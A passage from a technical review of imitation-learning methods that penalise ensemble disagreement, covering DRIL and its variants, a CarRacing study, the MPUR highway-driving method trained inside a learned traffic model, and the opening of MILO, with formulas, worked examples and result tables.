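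The clipped cost may work partly because it favours longer episodes. Over 1,000 steps, raising the share of familiar steps from 97% to 99% increases the total reward from 940 to 980. Surviving another 100 steps at 97% adds 94, more than twice as much. In Breakout, play continues for as long as the player returns the ball, so rewarding survival largely rewards good play.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that even a constant reward can outperform some learned rewards, depending on the task. The ablation therefore lacked a useful control, a version of DRIL with a constant reward of +1 and the usual cloning updates. Disagreement probably does more than reward survival, because the raw-cost version has no survival bonus and still scored higher than cloning in all three games.

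### Simulated robots

Four of the six control tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) involve robots in the physics simulator PyBullet. The other two are LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, and BipedalWalkerHardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. Brantley and colleagues again used pretrained agents as experts, with between 1 and 20 trajectories as demonstrations.

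Cloning was much stronger here than in the games, and in several tasks it matched the expert with as few as three trajectories. DRIL performed about as well as cloning on most tasks and was clearly better only on Walker2D with one, three or five trajectories. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on HalfCheetah and Walker2D but worse than both DRIL and cloning on LunarLander and BipedalWalkerHardcore.

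Brantley and colleagues infer that covariate shift may be less of a problem in these environments, which would leave little for DRIL to correct. Simchowitz and colleagues later proved that the errors of behaviour cloning can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, but this evidently did not happen on the tasks where three trajectories were enough.

### A comparison with equal tuning

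Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared DRIL with cloning and five other imitation methods on simulated robots in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, and gave every method the same tuning budget. The demonstrations came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories, whereas most earlier papers had generated their own expert data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Arulkumaran and Lillrank rebuilt DRIL around an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from old experience and so needs less practice in the environment. They also added a marker for finished episodes to the state, so that every method could correctly estimate the value of ending an episode.

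In their summary of six methods, they favour GAIL, which performed consistently well with few or many trajectories after years of improvements by other researchers. They also recommend AdRIL, a simpler method with one important setting to tune, and describe cloning as strong when data are plentiful. They do not single out DRIL.

### A continuous reward centred on zero

CMZ-DRIL, the method of Ford and colleagues, changes the reward to address two weaknesses. DRIL's reward has only two values, so it doesn't register a gradual improvement until disagreement crosses the threshold. It can also be positive or negative on most steps, which encourages the agent to prolong episodes or cut them short. The new reward at step i is

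rᵢ = −α(uᵢ − ūᵢ), where ūᵢ₊₁ = γūᵢ + (1 − γ)uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions and ūᵢ is a running average of its past values. Ford and colleagues set α to 10, γ to 0.99 and the initial average to 0. The imitator's reward is positive when disagreement is below its recent average and negative when disagreement is above it. Training still uses the cloning loss, with one pass through the demonstrations after each reinforcement-learning update.

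In the driving example, the standard deviation is about 0.014 in the lane and 0.3 when the car is half a metre off course. If the car has been in its lane for a long time, the first step off course gets a reward of −10 × (0.3 − 0.014), or about −2.9. If the next step reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, the reward is about −1.8. Under DRIL, both steps would get −1 if both standard deviations were above the threshold, so the improvement would not increase the imitator's reward.

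The formula also determines the total reward for an episode. Rearranging the rule for the average gives uᵢ − ūᵢ = (ūᵢ₊₁ − ūᵢ)/(1 − γ). Each reward is therefore −α/(1 − γ), or −1,000, times the change in the average during that step. Adding up the steps cancels every intermediate value, which leaves

total reward = −1,000 × (average at the end − average at the start)

If the average carries over from one episode to the next, a car that stays in its lane earns a total of about 0, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 1,000, and a car that crashes after two steps off course earns −5.7. A car in its lane therefore gains nothing by stopping early or by continuing longer than the task requires. Crashing is now worse than staying in the lane, which it was not under the raw cost.

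But this cancellation also weakens the penalty for going off course. A car that spends 100 steps off course loses about 181 in total, then earns nearly all of it back after it returns, as the average falls again. Long excursions are penalised overall only because reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If the car never returns, the penalty fades as the average catches up, from −2.9 per step to about −0.4 after 200 steps off course.

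Ford and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with very few demonstrations. In PyUXV, a vehicle with lidar steers to a waypoint past randomly placed obstacles. The expert was a simple rule-based controller, and its five demonstrations totalled about 300 steps. The other two tasks were the MuJoCo versions of Half Cheetah and Hopper, with one demonstration of around 1,000 steps from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the mean task reward over the last 100 training epochs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

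| Method | PyUXV | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −52.6 (45.0) | 708 (162) | 704 (248) |
| DRIL's two-valued reward | Not tested | 277 (60.9) | 244 (23.0) |
| CMZ-DRIL | −34.8 (29.4) | 1690 (360) | 1140 (514) |

The gain on Half Cheetah is large compared with the variation in scores. The gains on Hopper and PyUXV are less certain because the spreads overlap and the robot experiments had only five trials each. Ford and colleagues also trained agents with no reward and agents with the true task reward. CMZ-DRIL scored about halfway between the two, which is evidence that its advantage comes from the disagreement reward and not just from further cloning updates.

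CMZ-DRIL's trajectories were closer to the expert's than behavioural cloning's were, as measured by the Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two paths. Its individual actions were not significantly closer to the expert's, except on Half Cheetah. Ford and colleagues suggest that returning to familiar states may require actions the expert would not have taken. If so, error on individual actions is a poor measure of whether an imitator has learned to recover.

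The comparison with DRIL is less convincing than the comparison with cloning. In the 2020 experiments, DRIL roughly matched cloning on the PyBullet versions of these two robots, but here it got less than 40% of cloning's score. Ford and colleagues left DRIL out of the PyUXV test because they had no threshold for that environment. The original algorithm computes its threshold from the demonstrations, so their version may have differed in a way that put the threshold in the wrong place. If nearly every step falls on the same side of the threshold, the reward is almost constant and gives the imitator little to learn from.

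CMZ-DRIL changes the reward in two ways, making it continuous and centring it on zero. The CartPole failure suggests that centring matters when an agent can end the episode. The published comparison does not show how much the continuous scale adds, because it does not test a two-valued reward centred in the same way.

### DRIL in recent comparisons

Several recent studies did not include DRIL among their baselines, so its rank among current methods is hard to establish. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) compared six methods, including cloning, DAgger and GAIL, on navigation through unfamiliar labyrinths. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations without a separate classifier, as its non-adversarial baselines. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026)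 added GAIL and two other reward-based methods as baselines.

The results for those baselines suggest that DRIL is not the only unstable method. IQ-Learn scored clearly below cloning on three of the four simulated robots in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL was the most consistent method in the comparison by Arulkumaran and Lillrank, but in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* it learned erratically, had low success rates, and never succeeded on the ManiSkill robot tasks.

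In 2026, Petrazzini and Antonelo tested DRIL on a racing game with image inputs and continuous actions. Its largest gains over behavioural cloning came when only one demonstration was available.

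## DRIL in a simulated racing car

Brantley and colleagues had tested DRIL separately on image inputs and on continuous actions. In September 2026 Petrazzini and Antonelo tested it on both together in CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above. DRIL improved the imitators early in training, mostly those trained on a single demonstration, and then made nearly all of them worse.

### The task and the two kinds of policy

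CarRacing generates a new track for every episode and divides it into 250 to 350 tiles. Each tile the car visits earns an equal share of 1,000 points, and the car loses 0.1 points per frame, so covering every tile in 732 frames scores 926.8. An episode ends when the car has visited all the tiles, when 1,000 frames have passed, or when the car strays too far from the track, in which case it loses 100 points. An average of 900 over 100 episodes counts as solving the game, while random driving averages −32. The imitator receives the last four frames in greyscale and outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, the first for steering and the second for speed, from full brake to full throttle.

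A Gaussian policy samples each control command from a bell curve whose mean is set by the network. The curve has no limits, so the game clips commands below −1 to −1 and those above 1 to 1. If the mean for steering is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.3, about a quarter of the samples exceed 1 and become full steering. Clipping biases reinforcement learning because the update adjusts the probability of the sampled command using the result of the clipped one.

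A Beta policy avoids clipping. For each control, its network outputs two parameters, α and β, which define a distribution between 0 and 1 that the program stretches to cover −1 to 1. With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 8/10, which becomes a steering command of 0.6. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) found that Beta policies outscored Gaussian ones when both learned this game from its true score. Beta policies also did better in preliminary experiments for *CaRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for simulated driving.

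The best Gaussian agent and the best Beta agent from the 2021 work served as experts, with average scores of 897 and 913. In one trajectory that Petrazzini and Antonelo examined, about 73% of the Gaussian expert's sampled actions fell outside the valid range, so its recordings contain many commands at the limits of that range. The Beta expert's commands are spread across the range.

Each expert provided 20 trajectories that scored above 900, and imitators trained on either the first one or all 20. Each dataset had a Gaussian and a Beta imitator, for eight configurations in total. The ensemble always consisted of five Gaussian policies, even when the imitator was a Beta policy. After cloning, DRIL ran for about 3 million steps, or roughly 3,000 episodes.

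Each run produced three saved policies: the cloned policy that DRIL started from, the policy with the highest average game score over ten consecutive training episodes (the peak), and the policy at the end. Each policy then drove 100 new tracks with sampled actions and 100 with the mean action. With only one training run per configuration, the reported standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

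### A check on two familiar tasks

Before the racing experiments, Petrazzini and Antonelo ran their code on two tasks from the original DRIL paper. On Breakout, DRIL averaged 355 against cloning's 5 with one trajectory, and 339 against 7 with three. Its lead was similar to that in the original experiments, and both DRIL averages exceeded the expert standard of 300. The racing results are therefore unlikely to come from a basic error in the code.

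On LunarLander, where 200 points counts as success, DRIL raised the average score from 194 to 257 with one trajectory. With 20, it gave no gain, averaging 228 compared with 232 for cloning.

### Large gains from one trajectory, little from twenty

The racing results followed a similar pattern. The table shows the mean scores with sampled actions, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Expert | Trajectories | Imitator | Cloning | DRIL peak | DRIL end |
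|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | Gaussian | 30 (67) | 322 (208) | 39 (79) |
| Gaussian | 1 | Beta | 216 (108) | 348 (230) | 143 (111) |
| Gaussian | 20 | Gaussian | 437 (115) | 802 (197) | 218 (108) |
| Gaussian | 20 | Beta | 758 (237) | 572 (280) | 241 (140) |
| Beta | 1 | Gaussian | 75 (47) | 341 (246) | 184 (130) |
| Beta | 1 | Beta | 161 (156) | 200 (184) | 99 (121) |
| Beta | 20 | Gaussian | 137 (70) | 720 (289) | 240 (129) |
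| Beta | 20 | Beta | 794 (227) | 738 (277) | 267 (153) |

Petrazzini and Antonelo compare the best DRIL peak for each dataset with the best cloned policy, regardless of imitator type. With one trajectory, DRIL's peak was 61% higher for the Gaussian expert (348 against 216) and 112% higher for the Beta expert (341 against 161). With 20 trajectories, it was 6% higher for the Gaussian expert and 7% lower for the Beta expert.

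The differences with 20 trajectories are small enough to be noise. Each mean is taken over 100 episodes, so its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. The 44-point gap between 802 and 758 therefore has a standard error of about 31, and the 56-point gap in the other direction has a standard error of about 36. The gains with one trajectory are more than five times their standard errors, though a second training run could still have given a different result.

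The 112% figure also depends on how the cloned policies chose their actions. It uses only scores from sampled actions, but the Gaussian policy cloned from the Beta expert scored 194 when it took its mean action. DRIL's advantage over that score is 76%.

A cloned Gaussian policy scores worse when its actions are sampled because the cloning loss trains only the mean and leaves the spread unconstrained. With 20 trajectories from the Beta expert, the cloned Gaussian imitator scored 617 with its mean action and 137 with sampled actions. DRIL raised the sampled score to 720 but the mean-action score only to 656, so most of the improvement here probably came from less harmful noise rather than a better average command. In a Beta policy, α and β determine both the mean and the spread, so cloning changes the spread too. Petrazzini and Antonelo think this likely explains the high sampled scores of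 the cloned Beta policies.

Imitators of the Gaussian expert often scored higher when they sampled their actions. With 20 trajectories, the best DRIL peak scored 802 with sampled actions and 423 with its mean action. The experts also depended on randomness. In the 2021 experiments, five Gaussian agents averaged 890 with sampling and 370 without it.

### The decline after the peak

The scores peaked early in training and then fell. The policy that reached 802 ended at 218, and the one that reached 720 ended at 240. Five of the eight imitators finished below the cloned policy they had started from. With 20 trajectories, the cloned policies had scored between 137 and 794, but all four imitators ended between 218 and 267, so starting from a good policy did not prevent the decline.

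Petrazzini and Antonelo found DRIL's peak using the true game score, which an imitator would not normally have, but chose the cloned policies by prediction error on held-out demonstration data. The gains of 61% and 112% therefore reflect both DRIL and a better-informed choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). At the end of training, DRIL scored 143 points with one trajectory from the Gaussian expert, compared with 216 for the cloned policy, and 184 with one from the Beta expert, compared with 161. With 20 trajectories, the final DRIL policies scored about a third as much as the best cloned ones.

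Even with the game score, the selection rule could pick a policy worse than the clone. The rule starts with a best score of minus infinity, so the first policy to get a ten-episode average always replaces the clone. This is how the Beta imitator with 20 trajectories from the Gaussian expert could have a "peak" of 572 when its clone had scored 758.

*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls choosing a checkpoint without the true reward "blind model selection", and warns that its own learned reward may not suit this purpose even though it trains agents well. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations can favour worse checkpoints. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranked checkpoints of cloned robot policies on eight simulated manipulation tasks, and found an average correlation of −0.22 between the rankings by mean squared action error and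 by success rate.

Their alternative, RACE, compares each action error with the variation among successful actions in similar states and ignores errors within the normal range. It multiplies the scores of successive steps, so a large error early in a trajectory reduces the weight of everything after it. Its ranking correlated with success at 0.83. RACE needs successful trajectories that the policy did not train on, ten per task in these simulations, so it could not help an imitator with a single demonstration. It also cannot show whether a policy would recover from its own errors, so Kim and colleagues advise testing the selected checkpoint in deployment as well.

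### A reward that hardly ever changed

Petrazzini and Antonelo recorded the disagreement cost during the first 1,000 steps of DRIL training. It occasionally crossed the threshold for Gaussian imitators but rarely did for Beta imitators, even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track. The Beta imitators therefore received a reward of +1 on almost every step, including many that should have been penalised.

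If every step earns +1, an episode's total reward depends only on its length. The updates still change the policy, but they contain almost no information about which commands are better. Petrazzini and Antonelo explain the decline of the Beta imitators this way.

The little information that remains favours longer episodes, which in this game means slower laps. A car that completes the lap in 732 frames collects a total reward of 732, while one too slow to finish before the time limit collects 1,000. The training algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so this matters mainly near the end of a lap. With one tile and 268 frames left, finishing the lap forfeits a discounted reward of about 93, close to the maximum of 100 for any state.

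Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) warned in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that adversarial imitators with an always-positive reward may move in loops or take small actions near the expert's states. The racing study does not report this behaviour, so this weakness of the reward is not an established cause of the decline.

### Small commands have small costs

Disagreement may have stayed below the threshold because, as noted earlier, the cost aᵀΣa is low for small commands however much the members disagree. For a steering command a₁ and a throttle or brake command a₂, it is

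a₁²Σ₁₁ + 2a₁a₂Σ₁₂ + a₂²Σ₂₂

where Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the variances of the five members' steering and throttle predictions, and Σ₁₂ is their covariance. The code that Brantley and colleagues released already used this formula. For a discrete action it is harmless, because their code represents the action as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the formula then returns the variance for that action.

Petrazzini and Antonelo note that the cost of a continuous command depends on the command's size. The rest of this subsection describes consequences inferred from the formula. Their experiments did not test these consequences separately.

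Suppose the car is in an unfamiliar place where the ensemble members' steering predictions have a variance of 0.04, but the members agree about the throttle. A full steering command has a disagreement score of 0.04, and a command one-tenth as large has a score of 0.1² × 0.04 = 0.0004. If the threshold were 0.001, every steering command below about 16% of full steering would count as familiar.

The cost also depends on the direction of the command. In the same state, driving straight ahead at full throttle has zero cost, because a₁ is zero and the members agree about a₂. If the car is approaching a bend, this command takes it off the track, but its cost is still zero even though the members disagree about how to steer.

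This would also explain why the two kinds of imitator received different rewards from the same kind of ensemble. Gaussian samples often land at or beyond the limits, where commands are large and the cost is high, while Beta samples can lie well inside the range. The cost of a steering command of 0.3 is 9% of the cost of a command of 1 in the same state. Some of the Gaussian imitators' threshold crossings may therefore have reflected large commands rather than unfamiliar states.

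The threshold makes the problem worse because it comes from applying the same formula to the expert's commands. If the expert's commands are near the limits, an imitator whose commands are half as large will reach the threshold only where the ensemble's variance is four times as high.

Another possible explanation is that the five members made similar predictions off the track, for example because they all extrapolated in the same way from the same few images. Plotting Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ without the imitator's command would show which explanation is right. If the variances were high off the track, the sum Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂ would be a better cost, because it depends only on the state. Ford and colleagues already use the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions in CMZ-DRIL, but none of their three tasks used images.

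### Changes that did not stop the decline

The near-constant reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian imitators also declined and their reward did vary. Petrazzini and Antonelo tried modified disagreement rewards, larger ensembles and wider ensemble networks, but none of these changes eliminated the decline. They describe the modified rewards only in general terms, so it is unclear whether any of those rewards removed the effect of command size.

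They list other possible causes, including the two-valued reward, the fixed threshold, errors in the learned estimate of future reward, and the balance between cloning and reinforcement-learning updates. The training settings suggest that this balance deserves particular attention. Each batch of 2,048 driving steps led to at least 320 cloning updates, each using 32 recorded actions, for a total of about 15 million examples over 3 million steps. A trajectory that scores above 900 has fewer than 1,000 frames, so an imitator with one trajectory went through it more than 15,000 times, while the ensemble members made only 2,000 passes.

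The original cloning run stopped when the error on held-out data had not improved for 20 passes, but the cloning updates within DRIL had no such stopping rule. Overfitting to the demonstrations could therefore have contributed to the decline, independently of the ensemble. A run with the same cloning updates and no disagreement reward would test this, but the study does not report one.

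## Penalising an uncertain traffic model: learning to drive from highway recordings

DRIL has to run its imitator in the environment itself. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) avoided this in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* by training a driving policy entirely inside a learned model of traffic. Their method, MPUR (Model-Predictive Policy with Uncertainty Regularization), penalises disagreement about what will happen next on the road, whereas DRIL, which Henaff helped to develop a year later, penalises disagreement about the expert's action.

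### The recordings and the traffic model

The recordings come from Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cameras on a 30-storey building filmed six lanes and an on-ramp for 45 minutes. They contain 5,596 car trajectories and about 2 million time steps. Henaff and colleagues trained on 80% of the trajectories and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

Each state consists of a small overhead image of the road, centred on the car, and four numbers for the car's position and velocity. The image has separate colour channels for lane markings, neighbouring cars and the car itself. An action is a change in speed and a change in direction. The cameras could not record pedals or steering wheels, so Henaff and colleagues calculated the actions from successive positions.

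The traffic model predicts the next state from the last 20 states and an action. Often more than one next state is possible, because the driver ahead may or may not brake. A deterministic model averages over the possibilities, and its images blur as it predicts further ahead. The stochastic version therefore has an extra random input, z, whose values correspond to different ways the traffic could develop. While the model is being trained, a second network infers z from the true next state. When the policy later learns inside the model, z is sampled from a fixed normal distribution.

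Inferring z from the future can make the model less sensitive to actions. If the driver turned left, everything in the next image shifts to the right, and z can carry that information in place of the action. A policy trained in such a model gets misleading information about its own steering. Henaff and colleagues reduced the problem with "z-dropout", which replaces the inferred z with a random one in some training steps, so that only the action carries information about the turn.

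### Backpropagating through the disagreement cost

Training the policy takes four steps, repeated many times:

1. Take a short sequence of recorded states as the starting point.
2. Let the policy choose an action, let the traffic model predict the next state, and continue from that prediction for L steps.
3. Add up C + λU over the L predicted states, where C is a driving cost, U is the uncertainty cost and λ is 0.5.
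4. Pass the gradient of this sum back through all the predictions and actions, and use it to adjust the policy. The traffic model stays fixed.

The hand-written driving cost is a proximity cost plus 0.2 times a lane cost. The proximity cost rises when other cars enter a safety zone that lengthens with speed, and the lane cost penalises overlapping the lane markings.

For the uncertainty cost, the program runs the traffic model K times on the same state, action and z. Each run uses a different dropout mask, with a dropout rate of 10% in every layer. The cost is

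U = Σⱼ Varₖ(fₖ(s, a, z)ⱼ)

where fₖ(s, a, z)ⱼ is the j-th number in the state predicted with mask k. The sum covers every pixel of the predicted image as well as the predicted position and velocity.

This variance has a gradient with respect to the action. Suppose two masks predict that a steering command a will move the car sideways by 1.0a and 1.4a metres. The variance is 0.04a², with a slope of 0.08a. At a = 0.5 the slope is positive, so gradient descent adjusts the policy towards a smaller command, which would reduce the disagreement. DRIL's reinforcement learning has to try different commands to discover which ones reduce it.

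Predictions also become less certain further into a rollout, even when the actions are ordinary. Henaff and colleagues therefore measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of U on the training data separately for each number of steps ahead. They replaced the raw value with (U − μ)/σ, or with zero if that was negative, so the policy gains nothing by making the traffic more predictable than it usually is in the recordings. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, a raw value of 3 becomes a penalty of 2, and a raw value of 1.8 becomes zero.

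### Separating unfamiliar situations from unpredictable drivers

Dense traffic is unpredictable even where data are plentiful, so a penalty on all the variance could discourage the policy from driving near other cars. Henaff and colleagues split the covariance of the predicted state ŝ into two parts:

Cov(ŝ) = Cov_θ(E_z[ŝ | θ]) + E_θ[Cov_z(ŝ | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights left active by a dropout mask. The first term is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the prediction, averaged over z, differs between masks. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which measures how much the prediction varies with z under a single mask, averaged over masks.

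For example, suppose there are two masks and two values of z, one for which the car ahead brakes and one for which it doesn't. In familiar traffic, both masks predict a gap of 10 metres if it brakes and 20 if it doesn't. Each mask's predictions average 15, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 25. In an unfamiliar position, one mask still predicts 10 and 20, but the other predicts 16 and 26. The averages are now 15 and 21, so the epistemic variance is 9, while the aleatoric variance is still 25.

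MPUR penalises only the epistemic term, which it estimates from a single random z shared by all the masks. In the example, the variance of 10 and 16 is 9, which is correct. The estimate can be too high if the masks respond to z differently. If one mask predicts 10 and 20 for two values of z and the other predicts 20 and 10, their averages are equal, so the epistemic term should be 0, but the variance at either value of z is 25.

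### Low predicted costs and no successful drives

The traffic model learns only from recordings of ordinary driving. In other situations its predictions are arbitrary, and some will have a cost that is too low. Gradient descent adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost, so it tends to find these errors, a problem known as model exploitation. If the policy could drive on the real road, its crashes would provide new training data to correct the model, but the set of recordings is fixed, so the errors remain.

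Canziani reports in the lecture notes *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)* that, without a penalty, the policy found actions for which the model predicted completely black images. A black image contains no cars or lane markings, so its driving cost is zero.

Henaff and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the uncertainty cost:

| | Driving cost only | Driving cost and uncertainty cost |
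|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty cost | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean distance driven | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
| Successful drives | 0% | 73.5% |

The policy that never succeeded has less than half the predicted driving cost of the penalised policy. Adding half the uncertainty cost reverses the ranking, bringing its total to about 541, compared with about 0.33 for the penalised policy. The penalised policy's uncertainty cost of 0.4 also suggests that it stayed in ordinary conditions, because the recorded driving would itself average about 0.4 after the normalisation described above if its uncertainty followed a bell curve.

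### Comparison with imitation

Henaff and colleagues also tested MPER (Model-Predictive Policy with Expert Regularization), which imitates whole trajectories. It unrolls the same kind of traffic model but minimises the distance between the predicted and recorded states, with no driving cost or disagreement penalty. In the table, a drive succeeds if the car reaches the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road. The brackets show the variation across three training runs.

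| Policy | Traffic model | Mean distance (m) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | None | 209.4 | 100 |
| Constant speed and direction | None | 87.3 | 16.2 |
| One-step imitation (cloning) | None | 73.8 (7.9) | 7.3 (4.1) |
| Driving cost only | Deterministic | 11.9 (4.2) | 0 |
| Driving cost only | Stochastic | 17.1 (4.3) | 0 |
| MPER | Deterministic | 157.4 (0.7) | 63.7 (0.5) |
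| MPER | Stochastic | 70.0 (8.0) | 4.6 (2.1) |
| MPUR | Deterministic | 162.4 (2.8) | 69.1 (1.6) |
| MPUR | Stochastic | 166.8 (2.4) | 71.8 (1.0) |
| MPUR | Stochastic with z-dropout | 171.2 (4.5) | 74.8 (3.0) |

The cloned policy did worse than a car that never steers or brakes, although it was trained on well over a million recorded actions. It often veered into other lanes, as expected under covariate shift. An agent that Henaff and colleagues later released with their code, *pytorch PPUU*, succeeded in 82.0% of drives.

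Much of the improvement over cloning does not require a disagreement penalty, since MPER reached 63.7% success without one. Both MPER and MPUR train the policy on states that its own actions produced in the model, so it can learn to correct small errors. The best evidence for the penalty is that adding it to the driving cost, with the same deterministic model, raised success from 0% to 69.1%.

MPER probably fails with the stochastic model because it uses z values inferred from the recorded future. These values may already encode how the driver turned, so the policy's own action has little effect on the prediction. MPUR had a similar problem when Henaff and colleagues gave it inferred values. Even with z-dropout, its success fell from 72.1% to 30.8%.

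Longer rollouts through the traffic model greatly improved both MPUR and MPER. At 10 metres per second, a heading error of 2 degrees moves a car only 3.5 centimetres sideways in one step of a tenth of a second, but 70 centimetres in 20 steps. A one-step penalty would barely reflect this error, while a 20-step rollout passes the later penalty back to the action that caused it. Rollout length is limited in practice because gradients can vanish or explode as they pass through many predictions.

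### What the hand-written cost contributes

MPUR is only partly imitation. It has no loss for departing from the drivers' actions, and the recordings influence the policy only through its starting states, the traffic model and the uncertainty cost. The hand-written cost trains the policy to keep clear of other cars and stay in lane. The published comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the uncertainty cost alone, so it doesn't show how much of the driving skill comes from staying near the data.

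A policy could lower its driving cost simply by slowing down, because the safety zone shortens at low speeds. Some policies slowed excessively and then tried to speed up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that encouraged this.

### How much the replayed traffic explains

In these tests, one car follows the learned policy and all the others repeat their recorded movements. A recorded car will therefore drive into the controlled car if the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did. Henaff and colleagues accepted this because simulating traffic that reacts realistically would require a policy that already drives like a person.

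In *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by letting learned policies drive the other cars as well. They also replaced the learned prediction of the controlled car's own motion with exact equations for its position, direction and speed. The table gives the percentage of drives that failed.

| Method | Replayed traffic | Traffic driven by original MPUR | Traffic driven by MPUR with exact car motion |
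|---|---|---|---|
| Original MPUR | 25.2 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| MPUR with exact car motion | 15.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Planner with exact car motion, no uncertainty cost | 25.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Planner with traffic predicted independently of the car | 13.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the original method's failures disappeared when the other cars could react. Those cars still followed learned policies, so the lower failure rates are not estimates of how MPUR would do among human drivers. Computing the car's motion exactly also greatly reduced failures in replay, so some of the original failures came from errors in a part of the model that did not need to be learned.

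A planner searches for new actions at every step, whereas a trained policy produces one immediately. Sobal and colleagues left the uncertainty penalty out of their first planner because it made the search too slow to be practical. Even without it, the planner needed 1,163 milliseconds for each tenth of a second of driving, compared with 1.2 milliseconds for the policy. It also failed more often than the policy with exact car motion, but the penalty is not the only difference between the two.

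The independent planner avoids one form of exploitation without an uncertainty penalty. It predicts the traffic once, as if the controlled car kept its speed and direction, and then adjusts the car's actions using only the exact equations. These actions do not enter the traffic model, so they cannot make the predicted cars vanish. But the planner cannot anticipate how other drivers will respond to the car.

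Sobal and colleagues also ran three MPUR policies, trained from different random seeds, on 1,000 examples from the recordings. The policies' actions typically differed by about one standard deviation of all the actions, even though the examples were ordinary traffic. An ensemble of these policies would therefore be a poor detector of unfamiliar states, even if disagreement in the traffic model is useful.

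Replay remains a common test. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) used recordings from another highway, US-101, and reported that its method crashed in 9% of drives.

### Disagreement over long imagined rollouts

MPUR uses dropout masks in place of an ensemble. Henaff and colleagues note that such methods can underestimate uncertainty, because they may capture only one of several explanations that fit the data. In later driving work, *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (2024) makes repeated stochastic passes through a learned reward network and subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the mean reward. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) uses several traffic models trained on resampled data, and restricts imagined interactions where their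 mean predictions differ. MILO, covered in the next section, also uses an ensemble of dynamics models.

More recent experiments cast doubt on using disagreement far into a rollout. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that in world models, which predict a learned compact state, disagreement can stop tracking the accumulated error, so the policy trains on rewards that are too high. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured the problem in a simulated task where a robot pushes a block. One step ahead, disagreement among three predictors ranked the physical errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Over an imagined rollout of up to 50 steps, its ranking accuracy fell to near chance.

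Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery. One-step error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. The predictors did not use the block's response to earlier pushes, so they all missed the change in the same way. The highway equivalent would be a wet road that looks the same from above as a dry one. Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more diverse ensemble to help, because its members would still not use the relevant evidence.

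These results are compatible with the large effect of MPUR's penalty. The block-pushing test used the signal to rank errors on action sequences from a scripted controller, whereas training had pushed the unpenalised highway policy towards the model's errors, and its uncertainty cost exceeded 1,000. A signal too weak to rank moderate errors can still detect errors that extreme.

A model that predicts better is not necessarily safer to plan with. In a simulated navigation task, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found that a three-model ensemble had a lower prediction error than a single learned model (0.898 against 1.470). But with the same planner, the robot collided in 38% of episodes using the ensemble and 14% using the single model.

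More data may not prevent exploitation either. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran planned actions in a simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. This raised success on a maze task from 68% to 88% but made no difference on two other tasks. Training the model on small input changes chosen to increase its error worked better, with 98% success in the maze and gains of 16 percentage points on each of the other two. This training made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, leaving fewer false minima for gradient descent to find. MPUR's policy also learns from gradients through a learned model, so it could benefit from the same training, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test this training alongside a disagreement penalty.

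## Imitating offline with a penalty on disagreement between dynamics models: MILO

MPUR uses a hand-written driving cost. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) introduces MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data), which instead learns the cost from an expert. MILO uses two fixed datasets. The small one contains state-action pairs from the expert, only 100 for a simulated humanoid robot. The large one contains a million transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from a worse policy, the behaviour policy, which often scores less than half as much as the expert. The learner cannot act in the environment or query the expert.

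Neither dataset is enough alone. Suppose the small one holds 100 snapshots of a good driver, and the large one holds many hours of learner drivers weaving across the lane. The snapshots show the right steering in 100 positions, but not how the car gets from one position to another. The learners' recordings show how the car responds to steering, even when it is half a metre off course, but a policy cloned from them would weave too.

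### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

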